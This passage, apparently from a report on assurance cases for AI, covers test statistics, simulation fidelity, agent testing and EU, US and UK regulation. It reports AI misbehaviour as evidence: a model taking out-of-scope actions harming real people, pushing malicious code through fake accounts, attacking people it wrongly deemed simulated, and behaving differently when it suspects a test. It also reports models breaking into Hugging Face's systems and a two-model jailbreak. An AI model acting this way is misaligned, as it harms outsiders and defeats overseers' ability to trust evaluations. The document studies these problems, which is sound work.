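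These calculations assume that the testers draw the letters at random from the population that the claim covers, that the tool stays the same throughout, and that the scorers recognise every miss. They also assume that the testers fix the size of the test in advance and report every attempt. If a supplier submitted five versions of a tool, each with a miss rate at the 2% limit and a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 23%.

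Independence is the easiest assumption to violate. Suppose testers took 15 letters and reworded each ten ways to make 150 tests. If the tool always treated the rewordings of a letter alike, 150 clean results would carry only as much information as 15, and the upper bound would be 18% instead of 2%. Weaker dependence has a smaller effect. A common approximation divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of tests in each group of similar tests and *r* is the correlation between results within a group. If 600 letters came from 60 doctors, ten from each, and the correlation was 0.1, they would carry about as much information as 316 independent letters.

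### Very rare failures and cautious priors

The number of tests needed grows in proportion to how rare the failure must be. To show that a system fails less than once in a million uses, testers would need about three million tests without a failure. To support Buhl and colleagues' limit of a one-in-ten-million chance of catastrophe per year by observation alone, a developer would need about 30 million years of use without a catastrophe.

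*Bayesian* methods combine test results with a *prior*, a probability distribution that expresses what evaluators believed before testing. The simplest prior treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After *n* tests without a failure, the expected failure rate is then 1/(*n* + 2), or about 0.7% after 149 tests. But few people would defend that prior, and a more optimistic one could make almost any tool look safe.

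A more cautious approach is to use only the prior beliefs that evaluators can defend and assume the worst about everything else. Suppose the hospital's evaluators can justify, from the supplier's development records, a 60% probability that the tool misses at most 0.5% of urgent letters. In the worst case consistent with that belief, there is a 60% chance that the miss rate is exactly 0.5% and a 40% chance that it is just above 2%, where the claim is false but hardest to disprove. After *n* clean tests, the probability that the claim is true is at least:

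0.6 × 0.995^*n* / (0.6 × 0.995^*n* + 0.4 × 0.98^*n*)

After 149 clean tests this is 94%, although that figure is only as good as the 60% that went into it.

The method also shows that testing cannot strengthen some arguments. Suppose the evaluators could justify only a 60% probability that the miss rate was at most 2%. In the worst case, the rate would be either exactly 2% or slightly above it. No realistic number of tests could distinguish the two, so the guaranteed probability would stay at 60%. To benefit from testing, the evaluators need some prior evidence that the tool is clearly better than the claim requires.

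Bayesian methods do not remove the difficulty with very rare failures either. Suppose a mathematical proof makes engineers 90% sure that a software component never fails, and they want to claim that it fails at most once in 100,000 uses. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the guaranteed probability that the claim is true rises only from 90% to 91%, so nearly all the confidence comes from the proof. The tests are still worth running, because a single failure would show that the proof had missed something.

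### Whether the test inputs resemble real ones

An *operational profile* describes how often each kind of input or situation occurs in real use. If a test has a different mix of these, its overall failure rate can be misleading even when the testers recorded every result correctly.

The hospital's claim so far covers typed letters, which arrive as electronic text. Suppose it wants to extend the claim to scanned letters, printed pages that software has to convert from images into text. In an illustrative new test, the tool misses 6 of 600 urgent letters. The miss rate is 1% and the upper bound is just under 2%, so the tool appears to pass. The results for the two kinds of letter are very different:

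| Kind of letter | Tested | Missed | Miss rate | Share of test | Share of real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned | 60 | 4 | 6.67% | 10% | 30% |
| Typed | 540 | 2 | 0.37% | 90% | 70% |

To estimate the miss rate in use, the hospital multiplies each kind's miss rate by its share of real urgent letters and adds the results:

0.30 × 6.67% + 0.70 × 0.37% = 2.26%

This *reweighting* shows that the claim fails, because the expected miss rate is above the 2% limit even before the hospital allows for chance. Out of 1,600 urgent letters a year, the tool would miss about 36, four more than the limit allows. If the nurse found three-quarters of those 36, there would be about nine delays, one more than the case allows for missed letters.

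The uncertainty makes matters worse, because there are only 60 scanned letters. The hospital can calculate a 97.5% upper confidence bound for each kind of letter, so that both bounds hold together with at least 95% confidence. The bounds are 16.2% for scanned letters and 1.3% for typed ones. Reweighting them gives a cautious overall upper bound of 5.8%, nearly three times the limit.

The quickest remedy is to narrow the claim to typed letters again. With 2 misses in 540, the upper bound on the miss rate for typed letters is 1.2%, comfortably within the limit. Clerks would have to sort the scanned letters as before, so patients whose doctors send paper would get no benefit from the tool. The hospital would also need a dependable way to keep scanned letters out of the tool.

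The supplier could instead improve how the tool handles scans, perhaps with better software for reading images. The hospital would then need to test the new version on fresh letters, since the supplier may have used the four missed ones to find the fault.

Testing more scans helps the extended claim only if the tool missed more of the first 60 than usual by chance. Suppose the hospital decided in advance to test another 600 and the tool missed 9. The miss rate over all 660 scans would be 2.0%, the cautious upper bound for both kinds of letter would fall to about 1.9%, and the extended claim would pass. If the tool instead missed 40 of the 600, the hospital would be surer that the claim was false.

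Reweighting also shows how far the mix can change before the claim fails. At these miss rates, the expected rate reaches 2% when scans make up about 26% of urgent letters, so the hospital should keep counting scans after it starts using the tool. But the hospital can reweight only for differences that somebody recorded. If nobody had recorded which letters were scans, the overall result would have looked fine. A random sample of real letters protects against such unnoticed differences, at least until the mix changes. Adding extra letters of the rarer kinds makes the separate estimates for those kinds more precise.

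### Testing in a copy of the sky

Simulations make this comparison harder, because testers must show that simulated situations resemble real ones. Project Bluebird, a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the UK's leading air traffic control provider, has built a *digital twin* of UK airspace. This virtual copy uses real data and can predict what aircraft will do. Researchers use it to train and test AI agents that direct air traffic. An agent's good score in the twin is relevant to real airspace only if the simulated aircraft fly like real ones.

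Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, set out an assurance case for the twin itself. Its top claim is that the twin has "sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses". The case has four main arguments and eleven claims beneath them:

- The prepared data are accurate compared with the real world.
- The virtual airspace, including its replays of past flights, matches those data.
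- The predicted flights match the replays.
- The AI agents receive accurate information, and people can assess what they do with it.

This structure helps the researchers find the source of an error. For example, if a replay differs from the radar data, the flight predictor cannot be the cause. But each argument depends on the ones before it. Even if a predictor matched the replays perfectly, both could be wrong about the real aircraft.

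The case also defines an operational domain, the conditions in which the twin should be accurate. The domain covers civil flights between 19,500 and 66,000 feet in the area controlled from one London centre, and excludes emergencies. When the twin runs on live data, software should check whether the traffic is still within the domain and warn the agents when it is not.

Keane and colleagues require accuracy within each part of the domain as well as overall. They plan separate claims for each manoeuvre and aircraft type, such as descending Boeing 737-800s, because a good average could hide poor predictions for one type. The scanned letters posed the same problem at the hospital.

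Even aircraft of the same type descend differently, because their weights and their pilots' reactions vary. The predictor therefore generates a range of possible flights, and the researchers compare that range with real flights they did not use to build it. For the time that 737-800s take to finish their descent, they report two measures:

- The *Wasserstein distance* is 31.8 seconds. This is roughly the average amount by which the simulated times would have to shift to match the real ones.
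- The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance* is 0.158. At the moment when the two groups differ most, the shares of simulated and real aircraft that have finished descending differ by about 16 percentage points.

Keane and colleagues begin by judging whether the distributions look similar, and set no fixed pass mark for either measure. The figures therefore describe the mismatch but don't show that it is small enough. The researchers could set a pass mark by finding how large an error must be to change an agent's decisions or score.

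Some differences between the twin and reality are already known. The twin cannot yet simulate holding patterns, in which aircraft circle while they wait, so tests in the twin cannot reveal that an agent handles them badly. It also treats an instruction to fly faster than a given speed as one to fly at exactly that speed. The predictor's training data come from July to September 2019, and tests on flights from the same months would not reveal poor predictions in winter.

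Keane and colleagues present their framework as an outline of the evidence they still need, and do not yet claim to have assured the twin. They assume that they can assure the twin separately from each agent, but acknowledge that the two may behave unexpectedly together. The framework's main value so far is that it lets researchers replace a vague worry about realism with differences they can measure.

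### Whether the tested system is the one in use

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that evidence about one configuration cannot be assumed to hold after a material change. At the hospital, a new scanner could raise the miss rate even if the supplier did not change the model.

Testers sometimes deliberately use a configuration that differs from the one in use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an evaluation in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had given the model real internet access and switched off the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to general-release models such as Fable 5. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations.

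That 21% is important evidence about what the model may do if safeguards fail. It does not estimate how often customers of a general-release model will see such behaviour, because they have different safeguards and give the model different tasks.

### Agents in military command systems

AI agents can also change without anyone altering their software. Richard and colleagues examined what this means for military command and control, where commanders direct forces using information from many sources. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, which is meant to use AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The department promised rigorous testing.

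To see what such testing can establish, Richard and colleagues extracted 240 practices from 26 public documents, mostly from the US, the UK and NATO. They identified eight assumptions, in four groups, behind the practices and concluded that agents weaken all eight.

| Group | What testers assume | How agents weaken the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can describe the system's inputs, actions and connections in advance | Agents choose their own sources, devise new actions and may gain new tools |
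| Stability | Repeated trials are independent, and results stay valid until someone declares a change | Small early differences grow over many steps, and memories affect later behaviour |
| Composability | Parts behave in the whole system as they did alone | One agent's output becomes another agent's input |
| Supervisability | An operator can understand the system and intervene in time | Agents work quickly and their behaviour can shift |

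In one scenario, an agent recommends how to move military units. One recommendation is to send a maintenance unit to another support area. Another is to remove the unit protecting the main force an hour before that force goes into action. Testers normally group similar actions and try one from each group, so they might put both recommendations under "reassign a unit" and test only the harmless one.

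In another scenario, an agent maintains a shared picture of ships and aircraft as one team of officers relieves another. It stores its own guesses alongside the sensor readings without marking which is which. After several weeks, its memory may lead it to behave differently from the agent that passed the tests, but no rule requires a new test because nobody has changed the software.

Memory also undermines the statistics, because 149 runs without a failure are not 149 independent tests if the agent remembers earlier runs. Testers can restore the agent's original memory before each run, but then they are testing an agent with less experience than the one in use.

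Another problem is that good test results for individual components may not carry over to the system that combines them. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by using two models together, although each model complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The experiment did not involve a military system.

Richard and colleagues conclude that the argument is weaker than the evidence or the claims. Testers may follow every required procedure and still have no good reason to expect the same behaviour in the field. Narrower claims are easier to support, if the methods for testing them mature. One could claim, for example, that an agent works properly in one defined role, that software checks the agent's most serious actions against fixed rules, or that the agent's results vary from run to run by no more than a stated amount.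 Some evidence can come only from monitoring the system in service.

The paper bases its analysis on how agents work and how the documents describe testing. It includes no original tests of military agents, and classified programmes may already deal with some of the problems it raises. The paper gives strong reasons to question whether test results predict behaviour in the field, but it does not estimate how often they fail to do so. It also leaves open how to test whether operators can supervise agents effectively, which is a serious gap when governments promise human oversight.

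### How strongly a result supports a claim

A test result supports a claim only if the result would have been less likely had the claim been false. The *likelihood ratio* measures this:

probability of the result if the claim is true / probability of the result if the claim is false

Evaluators update a belief by multiplying the odds they gave the claim before the test by the ratio, so a result with a ratio of 1 makes no difference. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, Good and Turing used the logarithm of this ratio to measure the weight of evidence in wartime codebreaking. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer such measures to simply stating how confident people are after seeing the evidence, because those people may have been just as confident before.

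In the hospital's illustrative test, the tool passes if it misses at most 12 of 1,000 urgent letters. A tool with a true miss rate of 1% would pass about 79% of the time, and one with a rate just above 2% would pass at most 5% of the time. The better tool is therefore about 16 times as likely to pass. If the hospital had thought the two rates equally likely before the test, a pass would make the odds 16 to 1 in favour of the 1% rate, a probability of 94%.

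A brochure reporting excellent results is much weaker evidence. Suppose a supplier would publish such a brochure 95% of the time if its tool were good, and 80% of the time if its tool were poor, because it could select flattering results. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.2, which would raise a 50% probability that the tool is good to only 54%.

Further evidence is most useful when it could expose a different mistake. Suppose that after the first test the hospital puts the probability of its claim about next year's letters at 60%, mainly because it worries that doctors are changing how they write. Testing another batch of last year's letters would have a 98% chance of giving good results if the claim were true and a 95% chance if it were false, so good results would raise the hospital's probability only to 61%. A trial on this month's letters might have a 90% chance of success if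 the claim were true and a 20% chance if it were false, so success would raise the probability from 60% to 87%. Bloomfield and Rushby derive a general version of this advice, which is to look for evidence that would be surprising given only the earlier results but expected if the claim is true.

Evidence for one part of a claim can make the whole claim more likely without supporting the other parts. Learning that a playing card is an ace makes it more likely to be the ace of hearts, but no more likely to be red. Similarly, good results on typed letters make it more likely that the tool works on both typed and scanned letters, but they are not evidence that it works on scanned ones. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore require evidence for every part of a claim that has several parts.

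### Whether the system behaves the same when tested

*Weak elicitation* can make a model look less capable in a test than it is in use, which matters most for inability claims. Suppose a weak test would detect a dangerous ability 30% of the time if the model had it, a strong test would detect it 95% of the time, and neither gives false alarms. If both tests find nothing, both results might be reported as "no dangerous ability found", but the likelihood ratio in favour of inability is 1/0.7, or about 1.4, for the weak test and 1/0.05, or 20, for the strong one.

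Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that the company might be underestimating models' covert capabilities and how common *evaluation awareness* is, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested.

Evaluation awareness was widespread by late 2026. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend. A model can consider this possibility without acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts, Anthropic's own audits found signs in the model's internal activity that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier models ranged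 from 32% to 36%.

Neither figure shows how much better or worse the model behaved because it recognised a test. As cheema objects, Anthropic published little about the direction or size of this effect. Even if a model recognised every test, the inference from test results to behaviour in use would hold up if it behaved the same anyway, but recognising only a few tests could seriously weaken the inference if the model behaved much better in those.

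Clean test results are weaker evidence if a model can suspect that it is being tested. Suppose a bad model misbehaves half the time when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it never suspected a test, five scenarios without misbehaviour would be 32 times as likely from a model that always behaves well as from the bad model. If it suspected a test in 96% of scenarios, it would misbehave in 2% of all scenarios, and evaluators would need about 172 clean scenarios to reach the same ratio. If it suspected a test in every scenario, both models would always produce clean results, so more scenarios would not distinguish them.

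XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, in the investigation of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of the evaluation. Both explanations predict good behaviour in the test, so the test results alone cannot show which is correct.

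Bad behaviour in a test is more informative than good behaviour, even when the model thinks the situation is artificial. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in simulations. They found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A model in use could likewise wrongly decide that real people are simulated and attack them. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of alignment failures, whether or not the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

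The hospital can largely avoid the problem by mixing test letters into the ordinary queue in the same format, with nothing to mark them as tests. Developers of general-purpose agents have a harder task, because a realistic test may need a convincing imitation of a whole company, and giving the agent real internet access can put outsiders at risk. Until developers can show that a model acts much the same when it suspects a test, its good behaviour in scenarios it may have recognised as tests should count only as weak evidence in the assurance case.

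## Prescriptive standards and legal requirements

So far the hospital and its supplier have chosen their own claims, thresholds and tests. In regulated industries, standards bodies and lawmakers make some of these choices for everyone. A *prescriptive standard* lists the activities, methods or limits required of a developer. A *goal-based rule* states a required result and leaves the developer to argue that the system achieves it. Most rules combine the two, and the mix determines what the developer has to write and what an assessor has to check.

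### One requirement under both approaches

Suppose an aircraft program may deploy reverse thrust, which slows the plane after landing, only when the wheels are on the ground and the throttle is at idle. The developer has to show that this program was tested thoroughly enough.

The DO-178C guidelines for aircraft software, published in 2011, specify in advance how much testing is enough. They assign software to one of five levels according to how serious a failure would be. At Level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At Level B, they must also make every decision evaluate to both true and false. At Level A, which covers software whose failure could be catastrophic, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change that decision's outcome by itself.

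The extra tests at Level A catch mistakes that Level B tests can miss. Suppose the programmer wrote "or" where the requirement has "and". The program correctly deploys reverse thrust when the wheels are on the ground and the throttle is at idle, and correctly does nothing when the wheels are in the air and the throttle is open. These two tests satisfy Level B without revealing the mistake. Level A also requires a test with the wheels in the air and the throttle at idle, where the faulty program would deploy reverse thrust in flight. As few as 11 tests can satisfy Level A for a decision with ten conditions, which has 1,024 possible combinations.

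An assessor mostly checks that the records show the developer derived the tests from the requirements, measured which parts of the program the tests ran, and dealt with any gaps. The assessor does not have to decide whether this amount of testing is enough, because the committee that wrote the guidelines has already decided that.

A goal-based rule might state only that the software must not deploy reverse thrust in flight more than once in a billion flight hours. No feasible amount of testing could show that directly. The developer might instead prove mathematically that the program meets its requirement for every input, and add a mechanical lock that blocks reverse thrust while the wheels are up. The assessor would have to judge whether the developer proved the right statement, and whether one fault could defeat both the program and the lock. These judgments take more time and expertise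 than checking records, and two competent assessors might disagree.

The prescriptive rule loses most of its value when the software is a trained model. A neural network performs largely the same multiplications and additions on every input, so a single referral letter could run nearly all of the code in the hospital's tool. Testers could therefore achieve high coverage and learn almost nothing about which urgent letters the tool misses. Training changes the tool's numerical settings, which the coverage rule does not address. A goal such as missing at most 2% of urgent letters makes sense for any technology.

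### What the main standards require

| Standard | Scope | What it mainly requires | What an assessor mainly checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C (2011) | Software in commercial aircraft | Fixed objectives for each level | Records that the developer met each objective |
| ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) | Electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles | Activities and recommended methods, plus a safety case | Records of the work, and reasons for using other methods |
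| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | Driverless vehicles and similar products | A safety case that addresses listed topics | Whether the case is complete and well supported |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI in road vehicles | An assurance argument, and activities to support it | Whether the activities and evidence support the argument |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | A management system | Whether the organisation has the required processes and follows them |
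| ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) | Bodies that certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001 | Competent auditors and sound audit procedures | Whether the certifier is fit to issue certificates |

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. These ratings determine which of four integrity levels applies, and the standard lists recommended methods for each level. Developers may use a different method if they can justify it. They must also write a safety case, so even this largely prescriptive standard requires some argument.

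Carmakers use ISO 26262 for hazards that arise when equipment malfunctions, and ISO 21448 for those that arise when it works as built but still falls short, such as when a camera system fails to recognise a pedestrian in fog. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to AI and includes guidance on constructing the assurance argument. It is a *publicly available specification*, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard, usually while a field is still developing.

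UL 4600 goes furthest towards goal-based assessment. It requires the developer to write a safety case for the whole product, including its maintenance and its interactions with people outside it, but sets no pass mark for safety and prescribes no particular road test. It lists many hazards, topics and common mistakes to reduce the risk that the developer forgets something. For most entries, the developer can address the item or explain why it does not apply. An assessor independent of the developer then examines the case.

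This combination is a good model for other AI products. The lists pass on experience from earlier projects without forcing every developer to use the same solution. An explanation for leaving something out may still be unsound, so the result depends on a capable assessor.

### What a management certificate covers

A *management system* is the set of policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to run part of its work. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation has to set objectives for its AI work, assess risks, assign responsibilities, keep records and correct problems. A certifier examines a sample of this work and issues a certificate, which is usually valid for three years, with yearly visits in between.

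The certificate applies to an organisation, within a stated scope, not to a model. In Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, auditors at the accounting firm KPMG stress that ISO/IEC 42006 does not cover the assurance of individual AI systems. They conclude that neither standard alone provides the level of assurance the EU's AI Act requires.

Suppose the hospital's supplier sets its own target of missing at most 6% of urgent letters, tests the tool, meets the target and documents everything properly. The supplier could deserve its certificate, but at a 6% miss rate the tool would miss 96 of the hospital's 1,600 urgent letters a year, three times the 32 that the model claim allows. The hospital's figures are illustrative.

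The certificate is still some evidence for the narrower claim that the supplier has a procedure for telling customers about changes to the model, provided its scope includes the team that maintains the tool. The hospital should check the scope first, because the certificate might cover a different office or product line. It should also ask for records of recent changes, since an audit based on samples cannot show that staff followed the procedure every time.

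Compact distinguishes examining the processes around a system from testing what the system does, and recommends both. In its example, a fictional lender's AI decides who gets a loan and tells rejected applicants what would have got them approved, such as "if your monthly income was EUR 500 higher". An auditor who examined only processes would check that the lender has a policy on explanations and reviews them regularly. An auditor who tested the system could resubmit a sample of the rejected applications with the monthly income raised by EUR 500 and count how many it approved. If it still rejected many of them, the explanations would be false however good the policy was.

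### The case for each approach

Prescriptive standards make products easier to compare because suppliers run the same tests in the same way. Checking takes less work because assessors can learn one list and apply it many times, and developers know in advance when they have done enough. A new company also benefits from lessons that others learned from accidents. The good record of aircraft software suggests that a mature prescriptive standard can work very well, although the record alone does not show which of DO-178C's 71 objectives contributed to it.

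These advantages depend on experience that people do not yet have with most AI systems. Writing in 2022 for KAN, a German body concerned with workplace safety in standards, Adler and Kläs of the Fraunhofer research organisation recommended assurance cases where experience with a safety-critical technology is insufficient. They wanted regulators to focus on the claims essential to safety, usually those near the top of a case. A detailed requirement lower down may not be part of any valid argument that a particular product is safe. The developer would then pay to comply with it, and might have to give up a better design, with no gain in safety.

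An old list can also exclude a new technology. EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, does not recommend AI or machine learning at any safety integrity level. That is sensible while nobody knows how to assure such components, but it does not help an engineer find out whether a particular use would be safe.

Prescriptive standards fail most often through box-ticking, where developers meet the wording of a requirement without serving its purpose. Suppose a rule required every referral tool to be tested on 500 letters labelled by two clinicians. A supplier could comply by choosing 500 typed letters in which the family doctor had written "urgent" in the first line, and the hospital would not learn how the tool handles urgent letters that do not use the word.

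Goal-based rules have the opposite weakness, because a well-written argument can persuade people without being strong. Its author usually wants the system approved and decides what to include, so an assessor may check every step and still miss a hazard that the author left out. The case for the AI tender reviewer described earlier was clear and orderly, yet it used agreement between reviewers as evidence of fairness.

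A goal also has to be definite. Adler and Kläs observe that AMLAS, the York method for machine-learning components, does not define "sufficiently safe". If a rule does not define it either, the developer sets the threshold for its own product.

For most AI systems, regulators should set the top-level claim, the threshold and a few measures that nearly every sound argument needs, such as testing on data kept separate from training. Developers would justify the rest. Small buyers need the required measures most, because they rarely have staff who can find the weak step in a long argument.

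### Using a standard inside an assurance case

Compliance with a standard can serve as evidence in an assurance case, provided the author explains which claim it supports. The hospital's case includes a claim that unread flags and breakdowns cause at most two delays a year. If the supplier developed the software around the model under IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, there is reason to expect fewer breakdowns, so compliance supports this claim alongside the pilot records. How many urgent letters the model misses depends on what it learned, so compliance does not support the claim that it misses at most 2% of them.

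Authors can also write out the argument that a prescriptive standard leaves unstated. For the DO-178C rule on testing, it might read:

- **Claim.** The program does nothing that its requirements fail to account for.
  - *Argument:* the developer wrote the tests from the requirements. If they leave part of the program unused, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing or that part of the program has no purpose. The developer investigates each gap until none remains.
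  - *Warrant:* engineers can find unexplained behaviour by looking for unused parts of the program.
  - *Evidence:* the coverage report and the record of how the developer resolved each gap.

Writing out the warrant makes it clear why the rule doesn't work for a neural network. The warrant is reasonable for ordinary software, in which programmers write separate instructions for separate situations, but it is false for a network that uses nearly all its code on every input.

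The exercise also suggests a replacement for the original rule, which exposes situations that the tests missed. The hospital can pursue the same aim by listing the kinds of letter it receives and checking whether the test left any out, such as scanned letters, very short letters or letters about several patients. The new rule needs its own warrant, because the hospital can list only the kinds of letter that its staff have thought of.

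A developer who wants to depart from a standard can use the same method. The developer identifies what the required activity was meant to achieve and argues that another activity achieves it at least as well, which gives the assessor a specific comparison to judge.

### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for others that it classes as *high-risk*, such as deciding who gets credit. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment to check that the system meets these requirements. Compact compares the process to CE marking, by which manufacturers declare that toys, machines and other products meet EU rules. In some cases, an outside organisation called a *notified body* must carry out the assessment.

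The Act mainly requires providers to take measures and produce documents. They need a process for managing risks, suitable data, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight, and appropriate accuracy, robustness and security. They do not have to present a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe.

But many of these requirements cannot be checked without an argument. The Act sets no maximum error rate for a credit-scoring system, so someone has to explain why the system's accuracy is appropriate. *Harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, are intended to supply much of the missing detail. A provider that follows such a standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. When KPMG's auditors wrote their article, they were still waiting for the standard for carrying out the assessments.

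An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products. In December 2026, therefore, a credit-scoring company did not yet have to complete an AI Act conformity assessment, although data protection and financial rules already applied to it.

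The delay gives providers time to prepare, which governments also need. National authorities will do much of the enforcement for high-risk systems, but by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission who their single point of contact would be, although the deadline was August 2025. A provider's own assessment will get little outside scrutiny in countries without a working authority.

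If the hospital's supplier sold the referral tool in the EU as part of a regulated medical device, the August 2028 date could apply. The hospital shouldn't wait until then, because the assessment would cover the supplier's product and not its use with this hospital's staff and letters.

### General-purpose models in the EU

The Act has separate rules for *general-purpose AI models*, which people can adapt to many tasks. The rules have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), providers of the most advanced models must also address risks from cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights.

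The duties on every provider mostly concern documents, while those for the most advanced models are closer to goals. The Commission acts through its AI Office, which can demand documents, evaluate models and request corrective measures. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's market access and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

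Many companies use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter comes closer to requiring an assurance case than the Act itself does. Companies that sign it must explain why they consider a model's systemic risks acceptable and identify foreseeable conditions in which that explanation would no longer hold. In assurance cases, such conditions are called defeaters.

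The weakness is that providers set much of the standard by which others judge them. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, notes that the Code requires providers to justify their criteria for accepting risk but leaves them room to decide what counts as an adequate justification. In her example, OpenAI tested what GPT-6 Astra could do and counted its refusals of dangerous requests as successes, because the model might have been capable but unwilling. This makes OpenAI less likely to overlook a dangerous ability and more likely to overestimate one. Martino Lena finds the choice defensible but objects that OpenAI's report does not distinguish it from a purely technical decision.

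She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's life cycle where such choices arise. Each provider would state what it decided at each point and on what principle. These statements would reveal many warrants that safety documents now leave implicit and let the Office compare providers. Disclosure would not make a poor choice acceptable, so someone would still have to assess the reasons.

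The EU has few people to do that. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit has 36 staff. To use its powers to demand documents, the EU also has to know what to ask for. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

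### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using very large amounts of computing power. These developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model they release. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state.

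The law requires documents and disclosure, but developers choose most of the safety measures themselves. It does not require them to argue that the remaining risk is below a level set by the state. A developer could comply by publishing a modest framework and following it, but if it published an ambitious framework and broke it, the state could seek a penalty. Companies therefore have some reason to promise less.

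*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US research institute, explains this design. Because AI changes so quickly, lawmakers risk entrenching bad rules if they set them now and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 therefore relies on companies, which have much of the technical expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies have powers to verify what the companies report. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

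This is a reasonable way to begin, because regulators cannot write good prescriptive rules without evidence about what works. But disclosure produces useful evidence only if the documents are detailed enough for outsiders to find mistakes in them. *Trust but Verify* identifies how detailed the frameworks should be as one of the main choices California still has to make, and calls for a stronger system of evaluation there. A verifier could check almost nothing in a published sentence such as "we tested the model extensively", but could check much more if the developer set out its claims, test conditions and warrants, although SB 53 doesn't require that format.

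### Proposals in the UK

The UK has no law specifically for the safety of frontier models. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. AISI, which is not a regulator, tests advanced models through voluntary cooperation with their developers. This cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or that anyone will act if its assessment differs from the developer's.

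Three of the gaps would affect any future requirement for assurance cases. The UK has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable, it does not require evidence of safety before release, and it has no system for independently verifying developers' safety claims. These gaps are best closed together. If the UK required evidence but did not define acceptable risk, a company could still set its own standard, and nobody outside the company would know whether the evidence met that standard unless it was independently verified.

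The committee also suggests that the UK may need several kinds of law, including targeted rules for known risks and a general duty on developers to prevent harm. The targeted rules could be prescriptive, since lawmakers already know what they want to stop. The general duty would be goal-based and could apply to risks that nobody has listed yet. A developer would need some form of argument to show that it had met this duty, whether or not the law called it a safety case.

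These recommendations come from a parliamentary committee and do not bind developers. The government has moved in the same direction on one of them. On 30 November, the Prime Minister set out four principles for AI, one of which was that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing risks effectively (transcribed in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He presented the principles as the start of an international conversation and did not announce a bill.

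A legal requirement for outside assessment would not settle who chooses and pays the assessors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims still rely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies select. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed outside assessment could miss the most important risks and protect AI companies more than the public.

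Many existing UK laws may apply to an ordinary AI product, but no single body co-ordinates them. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls the legal landscape "patchy and confused". It also finds that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to identify the risks.

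If the invented hospital were in the UK, it could therefore be liable for failures in a model it had no way to inspect. It could reduce that risk by using the purchase contract to require the supplier to provide the test records that the case relies on, allow the hospital to run its own tests, and accept responsibility for defects that only the supplier could have found.

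## Evaluating the people and organisation around the model

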